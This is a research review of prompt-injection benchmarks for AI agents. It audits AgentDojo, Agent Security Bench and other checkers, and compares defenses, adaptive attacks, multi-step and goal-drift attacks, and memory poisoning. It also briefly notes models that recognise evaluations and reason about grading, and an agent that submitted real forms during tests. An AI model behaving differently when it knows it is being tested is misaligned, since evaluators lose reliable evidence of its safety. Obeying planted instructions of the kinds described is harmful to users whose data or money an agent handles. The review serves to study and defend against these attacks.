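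Some of that gain comes from tasks that used to be impossible, and some comes from a looser definition of success. Whether the looser definition is an improvement is debatable.

### Should an extra message fail the task?

The old Slack rule is defensible. A user who wanted Alice to have a summary would not want the agent to send her a stranger's link as well. AgentDojo's definition of utility under attack excludes runs with adversarial side effects, and the link is one. A checker that looks only for the summary would pass the run.

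But the old rule detects side effects only by accident. If the agent had sent the link to Bob, Alice's inbox would still have gained exactly one message and the run would have passed. An agent that split a long summary into two messages would have failed even without an attack. The rule also counts one event twice, as a successful attack and as a failed task, because the attacker's checker already records the link.

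It would be clearer to check separately for the summary and for anything the user didn't authorize, as SABench does with its list of permitted writes. Readers could then decide how much the extra message matters.

The revised checker may also be too lenient. In the run that Bhagwatkar and colleagues publish as an example, the agent sends Alice only the attacker's link and puts the summary in its reply to the user. They report that the original checker failed this run and the revised one passes it. Unless the published transcript leaves out a message, the original verdict was correct.

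### Lenient checkers and faulty tools

Other AgentDojo checkers had always been too lenient. In *Auditing Self-Evolution in Financial Agents*, Li and Zhu (2026) tested all 16 user-task checkers in the Banking environment before running any model. They gave each checker the correct final state and up to five faulty ones, such as a payment to the wrong recipient. A sound checker should accept only the correct state.

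Four checkers failed. Two could pass a task before the agent had done anything, because a matching record already existed. A third accepted the right amount sent to the wrong recipient, and the fourth returned "true" whatever the agent did. AgentDojo pairs each Banking task with nine attacker goals, so these four checkers score 36 of the environment's 144 attacked cases. Li and Zhu repaired three of the checkers and dropped the fourth task. They present their findings as faults in one version of one environment, not in the whole benchmark.

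Attack checkers also have errors. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), which tests a new defense, found that one checker counts merely opening a fixed web address as a successful attack. This affected 29 of 2,940 runs, and a manual review found no security violation in any of the 29. An error of one percentage point hardly matters when 34% of attacks succeed, but it could account for all the successful attacks recorded against a strong defense.

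*AgentArmor* (2025) describes the opposite error. Suppose the attacker wants the agent to forward a set of emails. If the agent forwards all but one of them, AgentDojo records a failed attack, although most of the emails have leaked.

Even a correct checker can give misleading results if the benchmark's tools don't work as described. Bellibatlu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?*, compared the descriptions of AgentDojo's 25 data-changing tools with their code and found that at least five don't do everything described. According to the description of the tool for canceling calendar events, a canceled event will no longer appear in the calendar, but later searches still return it. The tool for editing scheduled payments can't turn off a recurring payment, yet it reports that it has updated the payment.

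Bellibatlu and colleagues traced which task scores depend on data that some of these tools handle, but they did not show that any published AgentDojo score would change. They found a more serious case in MedAgentBench, which uses simulated health records. When an agent tries to save a record there, the environment replies that the request succeeded but saves nothing. The checker accepts that reply as evidence that the agent did the work. The MedAgentBench paper says that the environment doesn't carry out these requests, but the environment never tells the agent.

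### How Agent Security Bench counts an attack

*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has 50 user tasks, 20 ordinary tools and 400 attack tools. In each run, the agent first divides the job into at least two steps and chooses tools for each, then carries out the plan. An attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool, and the user's task succeeds if the agent uses all the required tools.

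In one example, the user asks a financial agent to assess an investment in a new sector. The agent plans to gather market data with one tool and analyze it with another. It leaves out the attacker's tool, which applies for fraudulent loans, but the benchmark adds it to both steps anyway.

Zhang and colleagues assume, plausibly, that an attacker can get a malicious tool into the agent's toolkit, for instance through a third-party platform. Bhagwatkar and colleagues object that the benchmark then overrides the agent's choice of tool, when an injection is supposed to work by persuading the agent to choose the malicious one. They reran the test with the attacker's tools still in the toolkit but let the agent choose.

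They report that GPT-4o's attack success rate fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. The starting figure appears to be a mistake. In their detailed results, 73.58% is the rate for GPT-4o with a defense that marks off untrusted text, and the rate without a defense is 67.50%. The fall is very large either way, but it was much smaller for the other two models:

| Model, no defense | ASR, attacker's tool added to every step | ASR, agent chooses its tools | Task success, no attack |
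|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.50% | 9.25% | 72.83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.58% | 52.92% | 100% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.92% | 10.75% | 59.92% |

The audit's conclusion that most of the original attack success came from the benchmark holds for GPT-4o but not for Llama, which still used the attacker's tool in more than half the cases when it had a free choice.

Another flaw may explain Llama's result. The benchmark checks only whether the agent used the required tools, so Llama, which tended to call every tool available, earned a perfect task score. The tools return fixed responses whatever the agent enters, and their order doesn't matter, so an agent could send a payment before checking the balance and still get full marks. An agent that calls every tool will also call the attacker's, so Llama's attack success rate may partly measure indiscriminate tool use.

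Bhagwatkar and colleagues add that any use of the attacker's tool sets the task score to zero, but their own numbers don't fit this. In the original version, Llama had an attack success rate of 62.58% and a task success rate of 96.42% under the same attack, which would be impossible if every successful attack set the task score to zero.

Shaw (2026), in *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, found a similar shortcut in a benchmark he doesn't name. The benchmark counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, even if the user's task needed the same tool. An agent that ignored the attacker and ran a database query for the user could count as hijacked. Shaw scored 258 attacked runs in two ways, first by the tool's name alone and then by what the agent had entered into the tool. The attack success rate was 21.7% by the first method and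 1.2% by the second.

The same benchmark had failed to deliver 39 of its 43 attack texts. Its software planted an attack only if a description field matched one of four exact phrases. Otherwise, it ran the case without the attack but still counted it. An earlier report based on this benchmark had listed a 62.8% attack success rate for Llama 3.1 8B. In Shaw's corrected version, the model reached the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never followed its instructions. He warns that this doesn't show that the model is safe, since his attacks were fixed in advance. Readers can't check the original errors without knowing which benchmark he audited.

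### A simple filter with a perfect score

Bhagwatkar and colleagues discovered the flaws while testing their own defense. A second language model receives the user's request and a tool's output, then rewrites the output to remove any instructions unrelated to the request. The agent sees only the rewritten version.

With GPT-4o on the original AgentDojo, this filter cut the attack success rate from 57.69% to 0%. This test used a different attack from the repair experiment, where the undefended rate was 34%. Utility under attack rose from 50% to 69%, but benign utility fell from 83% to 74% in the main results, or to 68% in the more detailed ones. On τ-bench, the attack success rate was also 0% with the filter. A detector achieved the same rate there, but the agent completed under 6% of its tasks with it.

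The auditors take the perfect score as a sign that the benchmark is too easy. Li and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about AgentDojo. The filter might do worse in an environment like AgentDyn, where the agent needs some of the instructions it reads.

The repairs to AgentDojo also removed one of the filter's apparent advantages. GPT-4o's utility under attack was 7 points higher with the filter than without it under the original checkers, but the two scores were almost equal under the revised version, at 72.6% and 72.2%. A likely reason is that the old checkers penalized the undefended agent for extra messages, which the filter prevented.

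For a harder test, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked the filter in three stages on AgentDojo's Slack environment. They began with a standard attack. If it failed, they tried templates that disguise the instruction as routine information, sometimes next to an obvious decoy. If those failed too, another language model revised the attack over ten rounds, using feedback from the defense. They put PromptArmor, a rival defense that looks for suspicious passages and deletes them, through the same stages:

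| Defense | Standard attack | Added by disguised attacks | Added by revised attacks | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The auditors' filter | 0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |

The filter did not keep its perfect score, but it held up much better than PromptArmor. The totals count a case as a success for the attacker if any attempt worked, so they are not comparable with success rates from a single attempt.

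In the last stage, the revised attacks beat the filter in a larger share of its remaining cases (17.5 out of 87.5, or 20%) than PromptArmor (3.5 out of 28, or 12.5%). PromptArmor's remaining cases were probably the hardest to attack, so this doesn't make it the stronger defense. But most of the filter's lead comes from the disguised templates, which its own designers wrote. They also say they couldn't fully reproduce PromptArmor's published results, so the version they attacked may have been weaker than the original. An independent group would need to repeat the comparison before anyone could rely on the size of the gap.

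### Code checkers and language-model judges

Most of the errors above come from code that consistently applied a bad rule. A language-model judge could avoid some of them, for instance by detecting that an agent leaked nine emails out of ten, but it can misread a run.

Code is also poor at showing why an attack failed. *Render Before Reading* (2026) reported an attack success rate of zero for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AgentDojo under its default instructions. The records showed that the agent often held back from financial actions when details were missing, so the zero partly reflected hesitation. The researchers then told the agent to act without asking for clarification. They also measured a relaxed attack success rate, which counts attempts at the harmful action even if the agent got the details wrong.

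In *INFUSE*, a language-model judge and a set of coded rules scored the same runs and disagreed on 10.8% of them. In about three quarters of the disagreements, only the judge flagged an attack, typically because the agent had begun to comply without producing the result the rules checked for. In the rest, only the rules flagged one, often because an ordinary action matched their pattern.

Model judges agree fairly well with people. *VPI-Bench* (2025) compared them with human labels on 100 runs. A majority vote among several models matched the human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the attack and 95% on whether it had completed it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone scored 91% and 93%. *MobileWorldSafety* (2026) uses a judge only for runs that code can't settle, and there the judge agreed with a human expert in 70 of 76 cases. Most of the disagreements were about whether the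 agent had read the planted text before it stopped.

A judge with 95% accuracy may still be too inaccurate for testing a secure agent. Suppose attacks succeed in 1% of runs, and the judge misclassifies 5% of successful attacks and 5% of failed ones. The measured attack success rate will be about 6%, and more than four in five of the recorded successes will be false alarms.

Newer benchmarks often divide scoring between code and a judge. *COPEX* (2026) scores 10 types of attack mainly with code and uses a judge for 15 others, which require interpreting what the agent wrote or disclosed. In *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026), code first extracts the relevant text, such as the body of an email the agent sent. The judge then answers one yes-or-no question about that text three times, and the majority answer decides the score. Because the judge never reads the whole run, it sees the attacker's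 text only if the agent copied it into its own work.

### Rules for a sound benchmark

Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks follow five rules:

- Don't add tools to the agent's plan or override its decisions.
- Plant the attack without replacing information the task needs.
- Check whether the agent achieved the user's goal, including whether it used tools in a sensible order, and give credit for partial success.
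- Report benign utility, utility under attack and the attack success rate together.
- Include stronger attacks that adapt to the defense.

They advise against using scores from InjecAgent, which doesn't measure utility, or from Agent Security Bench, and suggest their revised AgentDojo instead. It would still need a check like Li and Zhu's, in which each checker has to reject several wrong results before any model is tested.

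Shaw's software automates some of this. It won't start if the planted text has no valid location, if the user's task doesn't require reading it, or if the attacker's goal depends on a tool that doesn't exist. It also saves every tool call and its result. The benchmark he audited had kept only overall percentages, so nobody could have found its errors from the published results.

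## Do low attack success rates hold against stronger attackers and outside the benchmark?

Attacks that pursue AgentDojo's original attacker goals now rarely succeed against leading models. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on these goals by late September 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Single attempts succeeded 0% to 2.2% of the time, depending on the model.

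Comparing these figures with GPT-4o's 47.7% from 2024 would exaggerate the progress. The 2024 figure came from AgentDojo's urgent message, while Gong and colleagues planted instructions with no persuasive wording. Even in 2024, simple templates succeeded against GPT-4o less than 6% of the time. The new rates also rest on very few successful attacks. The published percentages fit roughly 130 cases per model, so between zero and three attacks succeeded against each model.

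*AgentLAB* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a fairer comparison because it tests the urgent message on both older and newer models. The message succeeded 62.5% of the time against GPT-4o, 2.08% against GPT-5.1 and never against Claude Sonnet 4.5, but it still worked 41% of the time against Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models have therefore improved, though unevenly.

### Wrong results that look right

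In most of AgentDojo's attacks, the attacker wants the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task. In one banking case, the user wants a recurring payment for the amount they usually pay for Spotify, and the attacker wants the agent to change the user's password. An agent could resist this attack by ignoring any instruction unrelated to payments.

Gong and colleagues built NTBench to test attack goals that stay close to the task. In the same banking case, one attack tries to make the agent schedule the payment a day late, and another tries to raise the amount from 50 to 51. To create these attacks, a language model receives the task and a correct solution, then proposes slightly altered outcomes and instructions that might cause them. One track targets incorrect results and the other targets harmful ones. In a sample of the agent tasks, human experts confirmed 98% of the incorrect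 goals and 92% of the harmful ones.

Each case allows three attempts, and the attacker wins if any of them succeeds. The attempts use three different instructions, fixed in advance and identical for every model. These are the results on AgentDojo's tasks:

| Model | Original goals, one attempt | Original goals, three attempts | Incorrect results, three attempts | Harmful results, three attempts |
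|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 2.3% | 32.4% | 5.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.2% | 5.9% | 32.2% | 8.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7% | 4.4% | 27.6% | 12.8% |
| Meta SecAlign | 1.6% | 1.6% | 21.5% | 5.2% |
| Kimi K3 | 1.5% | 1.5% | 16.4% | 8.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.0% | 1.5% | 10.9% | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.7% | 1.5% | 7.5% | 2.8% |

GPT-5.6 Sol looks almost as secure as Claude Opus 5 on the original goals, but it is more than four times as likely to produce an incorrect result an attacker asked for. Meta SecAlign's rate also rises sharply, even though its developers trained it to resist injection.

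Attack success rises much less on the harmful track. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the increase from 2.3% to 5.7% is about five cases. The AgentDojo results therefore mainly show that attackers can corrupt the details of a task, and are weaker evidence that attackers can cause serious harm. The increase was larger on two other tests. On AgentDyn, whose tasks require the agent to follow some third-party instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate rose from 2.1% for the original goals to 14.7% for harmful ones. In a code-completion test, where one harmful goal was to switch off a security check, its rate rose from 0% to 49.5%.

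Part of the difference between the tracks may come from the scoring. For the original goals, AgentDojo's checkers inspect the environment state after the run. For the new goals, NTBench usually checks only whether the agent made the specified tool call with the right key details. The model that wrote the attacks also saw a correct solution to each task, which an outsider wouldn't have. Attackers also usually want something in particular, and Gong and colleagues say their results don't show that staying close to the task would help someone who has already decided what to steal.

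These attacks are hard to block by restricting an agent's tools, because the agent needs the payment tool whether it pays 50 or 51. A defense would have to check the amount against what the user asked for.

### One attempt or twenty-five

Someone who can send one email can usually send another. If each attempt has a probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

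1 − (1 − p)^k

With a 2% chance per attempt, 25 attempts give 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. A hundred attempts give about 87%.

However, independence is a strong assumption. As with pass^k, the result depends on whether an agent's failures are spread evenly across tasks or always occur on the same ones. An agent that follows the attack every time in two tasks out of 100, and never in the other 98, also has a 2% rate, but repeating the attack does not raise it.

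Real agents fall somewhere between these extremes. CAISI tested five attacker goals against Claude 3.5 Sonnet in AgentDojo. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, nearly all the attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts, so some must have failed repeatedly.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* found a similar pattern with GPT-5. The researchers ran an automated search for attacks four separate times and tested each resulting attack six times on each of 80 pairs of a user task and an attacker's goal, making 24 runs per pair. On average, 4.7% of the runs succeeded. If every run had independently had that chance of success, the attacks would have succeeded at least once on about 68% of the pairs, but they did so on only 30%. A version of the search that tailored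 the attack to each pair had almost the same average success rate, 4.5%, but succeeded on only about 14% of the pairs, so its successes were more concentrated.

The formula therefore gives an upper limit, not a forecast, for an attacker who keeps repeating the same attack. An attacker who learns from each failure may exceed that limit.

Whether attempts succeed independently doesn't matter to an attacker who targets many people once each and only cares about the total. If 2% of single attempts succeed on average, sending the email to 10,000 similar assistants would hijack about 200 of them, however the successes are distributed.

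### Attacks designed for the model

*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers call an attack *adaptive* in two senses. The attacker may know how the defense works and design the attack around it, or may try something, see what the agent does and revise the attack. Both kinds of attack are stronger than a fixed template. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites a study of 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

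Government testers at CAISI, working with the UK AI Security Institute, attacked the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's attacks. They developed new attacks on some of the Workspace tasks and tested them on held-out ones. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments, though they were developed only for Workspace.

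That model is now old, but the public test in Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo* still includes only the standard urgent message, and its documentation notes that the stronger attacks aren't publicly available. Anyone who measures a low attack success rate with it has tested a model against an attack that its developer may have trained it to resist.

CAISI also added more damaging goals, in which the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address, sends all of the user's cloud files to a stranger, or sends personalized phishing emails to everyone the user is meeting. The agent frequently complied with all three kinds of goal. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, because an average gives a harmless email to a stranger the same weight as a ransom demand after the agent has stolen and deleted the user's files.

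The result of an adaptive test also depends on how good the attacker is. In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, one language model writes the attacks and revises them after seeing how the agent responds. General-purpose attacks against GPT-5 succeeded in 0.4% of runs when GPT-5-mini wrote them and 4.7% when GPT-5 did. An evaluator who used only the weaker attacker would have measured a success rate about 12 times lower and concluded that GPT-5 was much more secure.

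GPT-5 still resisted attacks far better than Qwen3-4B, a small open model against which the same method succeeded 45.2% of the time. False claims of authority often worked on Qwen but mostly failed on GPT-5. The attacks that succeeded against GPT-5 tended to fit in with the user's task, as did the attacks that worked best in NTBench. However, general-purpose attacks developed in the other three environments never succeeded against GPT-5 in Travel.

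Evaluators who test a model with attacks developed on a weaker one will probably underestimate the risk. Attacks that a different, gradient-based method had tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded less than 2% of the time against GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. CAISI reports that in the public contest against 13 leading models, attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the weaker ones, but not the reverse.

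Selecting attacks that have already worked has the opposite effect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a study of an earlier contest, collected 1.8 million attacks on agents built on 22 models. Just over 60,000 succeeded, or about 3%. The organizers then built a benchmark from the contest data, and its attacks succeeded almost 100% of the time across the agents they tested. The rates differ because the 3% counts every attempt, including clumsy first tries, while the benchmark draws on what the contestants had learned.

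Comparisons between models are more useful when every model faces the same attacks. In a later evaluation, CAISI found DeepSeek's models easier to hijack than leading US models. In some cases, the DeepSeek models sent phishing emails, ran malware or gave away users' login details.

### Attacks spread over several steps

In AgentDojo, the attacker gets one message to the agent. During a longer task, the agent may read hostile text several times, and each piece can prepare for the next. Jiang and colleagues test this in AgentLAB, which has 644 cases in 28 environments, including WebShop and those from AgentDojo.

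One type of attack splits the attacker's goal into smaller actions and links them to the user's task through plausible intermediate steps. For example, if the user wants to add a calendar event, a planted message might first give the agent a reason to search the inbox, so that sending an email afterward seems natural. One language model plans the sequence, and another writes the messages and revises them based on the agent's behavior.

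| Model | ASR, one urgent message | ASR, several connected messages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 41.0% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.08% | 21.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.1 has the largest relative increase, from almost never following the attacker to doing so in about one case in five. Part of the increase may come from the extra chances, since the longer attack reaches the agent several times and adapts as it goes. Jiang and colleagues varied the number of steps and the number of revisions separately on GPT-4o and an open Qwen model, and found that allowing more steps raised the attack success rate more.

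Claude Sonnet 4.5's two 0% attack success rates apply only to this type of attack. Attacks succeeded 38.8% of the time when planted text entered the agent's long-term memory and influenced a later job, and 73.3% of the time when the attacker was the user and split a harmful job into harmless-looking tool calls.

Another type of attack gradually changes the agent's goal. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a shopping agent that should look for low prices but keeps reading product descriptions that promote other priorities, such as a particular brand. No single description looks like an attack. These attacks succeeded 73.7% of the time against GPT-5.1 and 5.3% against Claude. They are closer to what an ordinary dishonest seller might do than the absurdly priced products that UDora planted in WebShop.

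Defenses designed for single messages gave mixed results against the connected messages. Repeating the user's request at every step lowered the attack success rate on GPT-5.1 only from 21.5% to 20.8%, while a detector lowered it to 2.8%. But detectors have blocked a lot of legitimate work in other tests, so that reduction is hard to judge without knowing how often the agent completed its tasks with the same detector running.

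### Thousands of attacks, a few ideas

Even if an agent has faced thousands of successful attacks, many of them may be the same attack in different words. He and colleagues studied this with two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer. Both train a language model to write injections by rewarding it when one works. The reward encourages the model to find one effective trick and keep using it, a failure known as *mode collapse*.

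The two tools attacked the same small model, Qwen3-4B, on 560 practice tasks. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, gives the totals. He and colleagues then retrained Qwen on each tool's successful attacks and tested both retrained versions against three kinds of attack that neither had seen:

| | PISmith | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| Share of practice tasks in which an attack succeeded | 68.75% | 33.39% |
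| Successful attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| ASR after retraining, strongest new attack | 47.5% | 27.5% |

The tool that found more attacks produced the weaker defense. He and colleagues attribute this partly to repetition. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, so a tool can satisfy them by rephrasing a sentence or adding irrelevant text.

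The final percentages represent 19 and 11 hijacked tasks out of 40. The researchers chose those 40 because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. A gap of eight tasks could be due to chance, although Zorz reports the same pattern in three of the four setups the team tried. The tools also differ in ways other than variety, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

PIPETTE, He and colleagues' own system, gives the attacking model an extra reward when an attack succeeds with a new strategy. It also trains the agent to finish the user's task instead of giving up when it sees something suspicious. On AgentDojo, standard attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against the small models trained this way. Attacks revised repeatedly over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 hard cases, so even this defense looks weaker against a persistent attacker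 than against a fixed list of attacks.

Repetition can mislead evaluators as well as developers. Damianakis and Psounis cite an experiment with a tool called ASPIRE, in which a search that concentrated on known successes reached an attack success rate of 45.5%, while a search for new approaches reached 40.0%. Despite its lower success rate, the second search found 81 distinct weaknesses, compared with 24 for the first, so someone trying to fix the agent would learn far more from it.

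Damianakis and Psounis's tool, AutoPI, works through a published classification of injection methods, with six classes and 34 techniques, and reports how many succeed at least once. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, it found a working attack in all six classes and for more than 90% of the techniques. No other tool they tested covered more than 65%. This comparison favors AutoPI, because the classification that guides its search is also used to measure its success. But the classification also helps evaluators notice which attacks they left out. According to Damianakis and Psounis, common agent benchmarks cover only two to four of the six classes.

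Training a model against one kind of injection can also make it more vulnerable to another. Damianakis and Psounis report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognize injections in tool outputs, early versions became more likely to follow instructions hidden in text the user had pasted. A test with attacks only in tool outputs would have shown an improvement and missed the new weakness.

### What developers report

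Developers run injection tests before releasing a model, but their results are hard to compare. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 reports the lowest attack success rate yet on an external benchmark from Gray Swan, the company that hosted the contest with 13 models. The Sonnet 5 system card reports better resistance than Sonnet 4.6, based partly on a new benchmark. A new benchmark may be a better test, but its scores can't be compared with those in older cards unless the developer also runs the older models on it.

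OpenAI uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports results from an August update to the GPT-5.6 system card. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's rules. Indirect attacks, in which hostile text reaches the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. These rates come from OpenAI's test environments and do not measure the chance that a real product will be breached.

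OpenAI reports in its safety overview that jailbreaks are much less effective against its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, than they were against GPT-5.6 Sol, even in longer runs. But a user who writes a jailbreak is a different attacker from a stranger who plants text in an email, and GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that attack success rates for the two can differ widely.

Damianakis and Psounis cite a test of Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in which an adaptive attacker had 150 attempts at each scenario. The model withstood all of them in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker was limited to one class of technique. The limited attacker's greater success suggests that the general search had not fully explored that technique.

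OpenAI's 3.77% and Google's 40% measure different things, so they don't show that OpenAI's model is ten times as secure. OpenAI's figure is an average over attempts, while Google's is the share of scenarios in which at least one of 150 attempts succeeded. If each attempt on OpenAI's model had an independent 3.77% chance of success, 150 attempts would break nearly every scenario. If attacks always worked in a few scenarios and never in the rest, the share would stay at 3.77%. The average isn't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth, and the two companies' scenarios and attackers also differ.

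A fair comparison would use the same scenarios, attacker and number of attempts, and would treat safeguards consistently. Testing a model alone shows how well its training works, while testing it with a finished product's filters and permission checks shows what a customer would face. A low attack success rate in the second test may come mostly from the filters, which a company building its own agent on the model might not have.

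The same model can score very differently across tests. GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate was 0.05% in OpenAI's direct tests, 3.77% in its indirect tests and 32.4% in NTBench's test for incorrect results on AgentDojo's tasks. The tests differ in who attacks, what the attacker wants and how many attempts are allowed.

### Does a simulation predict what happens in use?

Simulated tests give the attacker some unrealistic advantages. The hostile text usually appears where the agent is certain to read it. In AutoPI's tests, the attacker also knows the user's request and learns after each attempt whether it worked. Damianakis and Psounis note that real attackers rarely know so much, and that every failed attempt risks detection. They conclude that their attack success rates don't estimate the risk in actual use. The rates also don't set an upper limit on that risk, since attackers may use methods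 that the tests leave out.

Other features of a simulation make the agent look safer than it is. A simulated job may involve a few dozen emails and take four steps, while a real assistant may work for hours with years of correspondence and a memory of earlier jobs. AgentLAB's results suggest that longer exposure helps the attacker.

A model may also recognize that it is being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) discusses cases in which the model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded. The card cautions that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings" and should be considered alongside evidence that the model can tell when it is being evaluated. The same concern applies to injection tests. AgentDojo's tasks and attacks have been public since 2024, so a model may have seen them in training, and an agent that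 recognizes the test might be more careful than it would be with a real inbox.

The obvious test would be to compare simulated results with real ones. Yao and colleagues did this for ordinary shopping by running their WebShop agents on Amazon and eBay. Security researchers can't easily do the same, because planting hostile text on a real site could hijack the agents of people who never agreed to take part. They could set up their own accounts and pages, but then they would still be choosing what the agent reads, as they do in a simulation.

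Live web access creates a different danger in agent tests, even when nobody plants an attack. Anthropic cut off live web access for its internal evaluations because of incidents in which Claude submitted real forms while trying to do its assigned work. An injection test is designed to make the agent misbehave, so a mistake in the setup could send real phishing emails or real stolen data to someone outside the test.

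Researchers can keep some of the realism without the live connection. For its tests of malicious downloads, CAISI gave the agent a command line on a real Linux system inside a container. The agent's commands had their normal effects, but on a stand-in for the user's computer. WASP similarly runs working copies of Reddit and GitLab. Such copies reproduce how the software behaves, but not the constantly changing content or the other people on the site. Evaluators also need to check that a copy is isolated before they add an attacker, since Anthropic found configuration mistakes in its own test environments.
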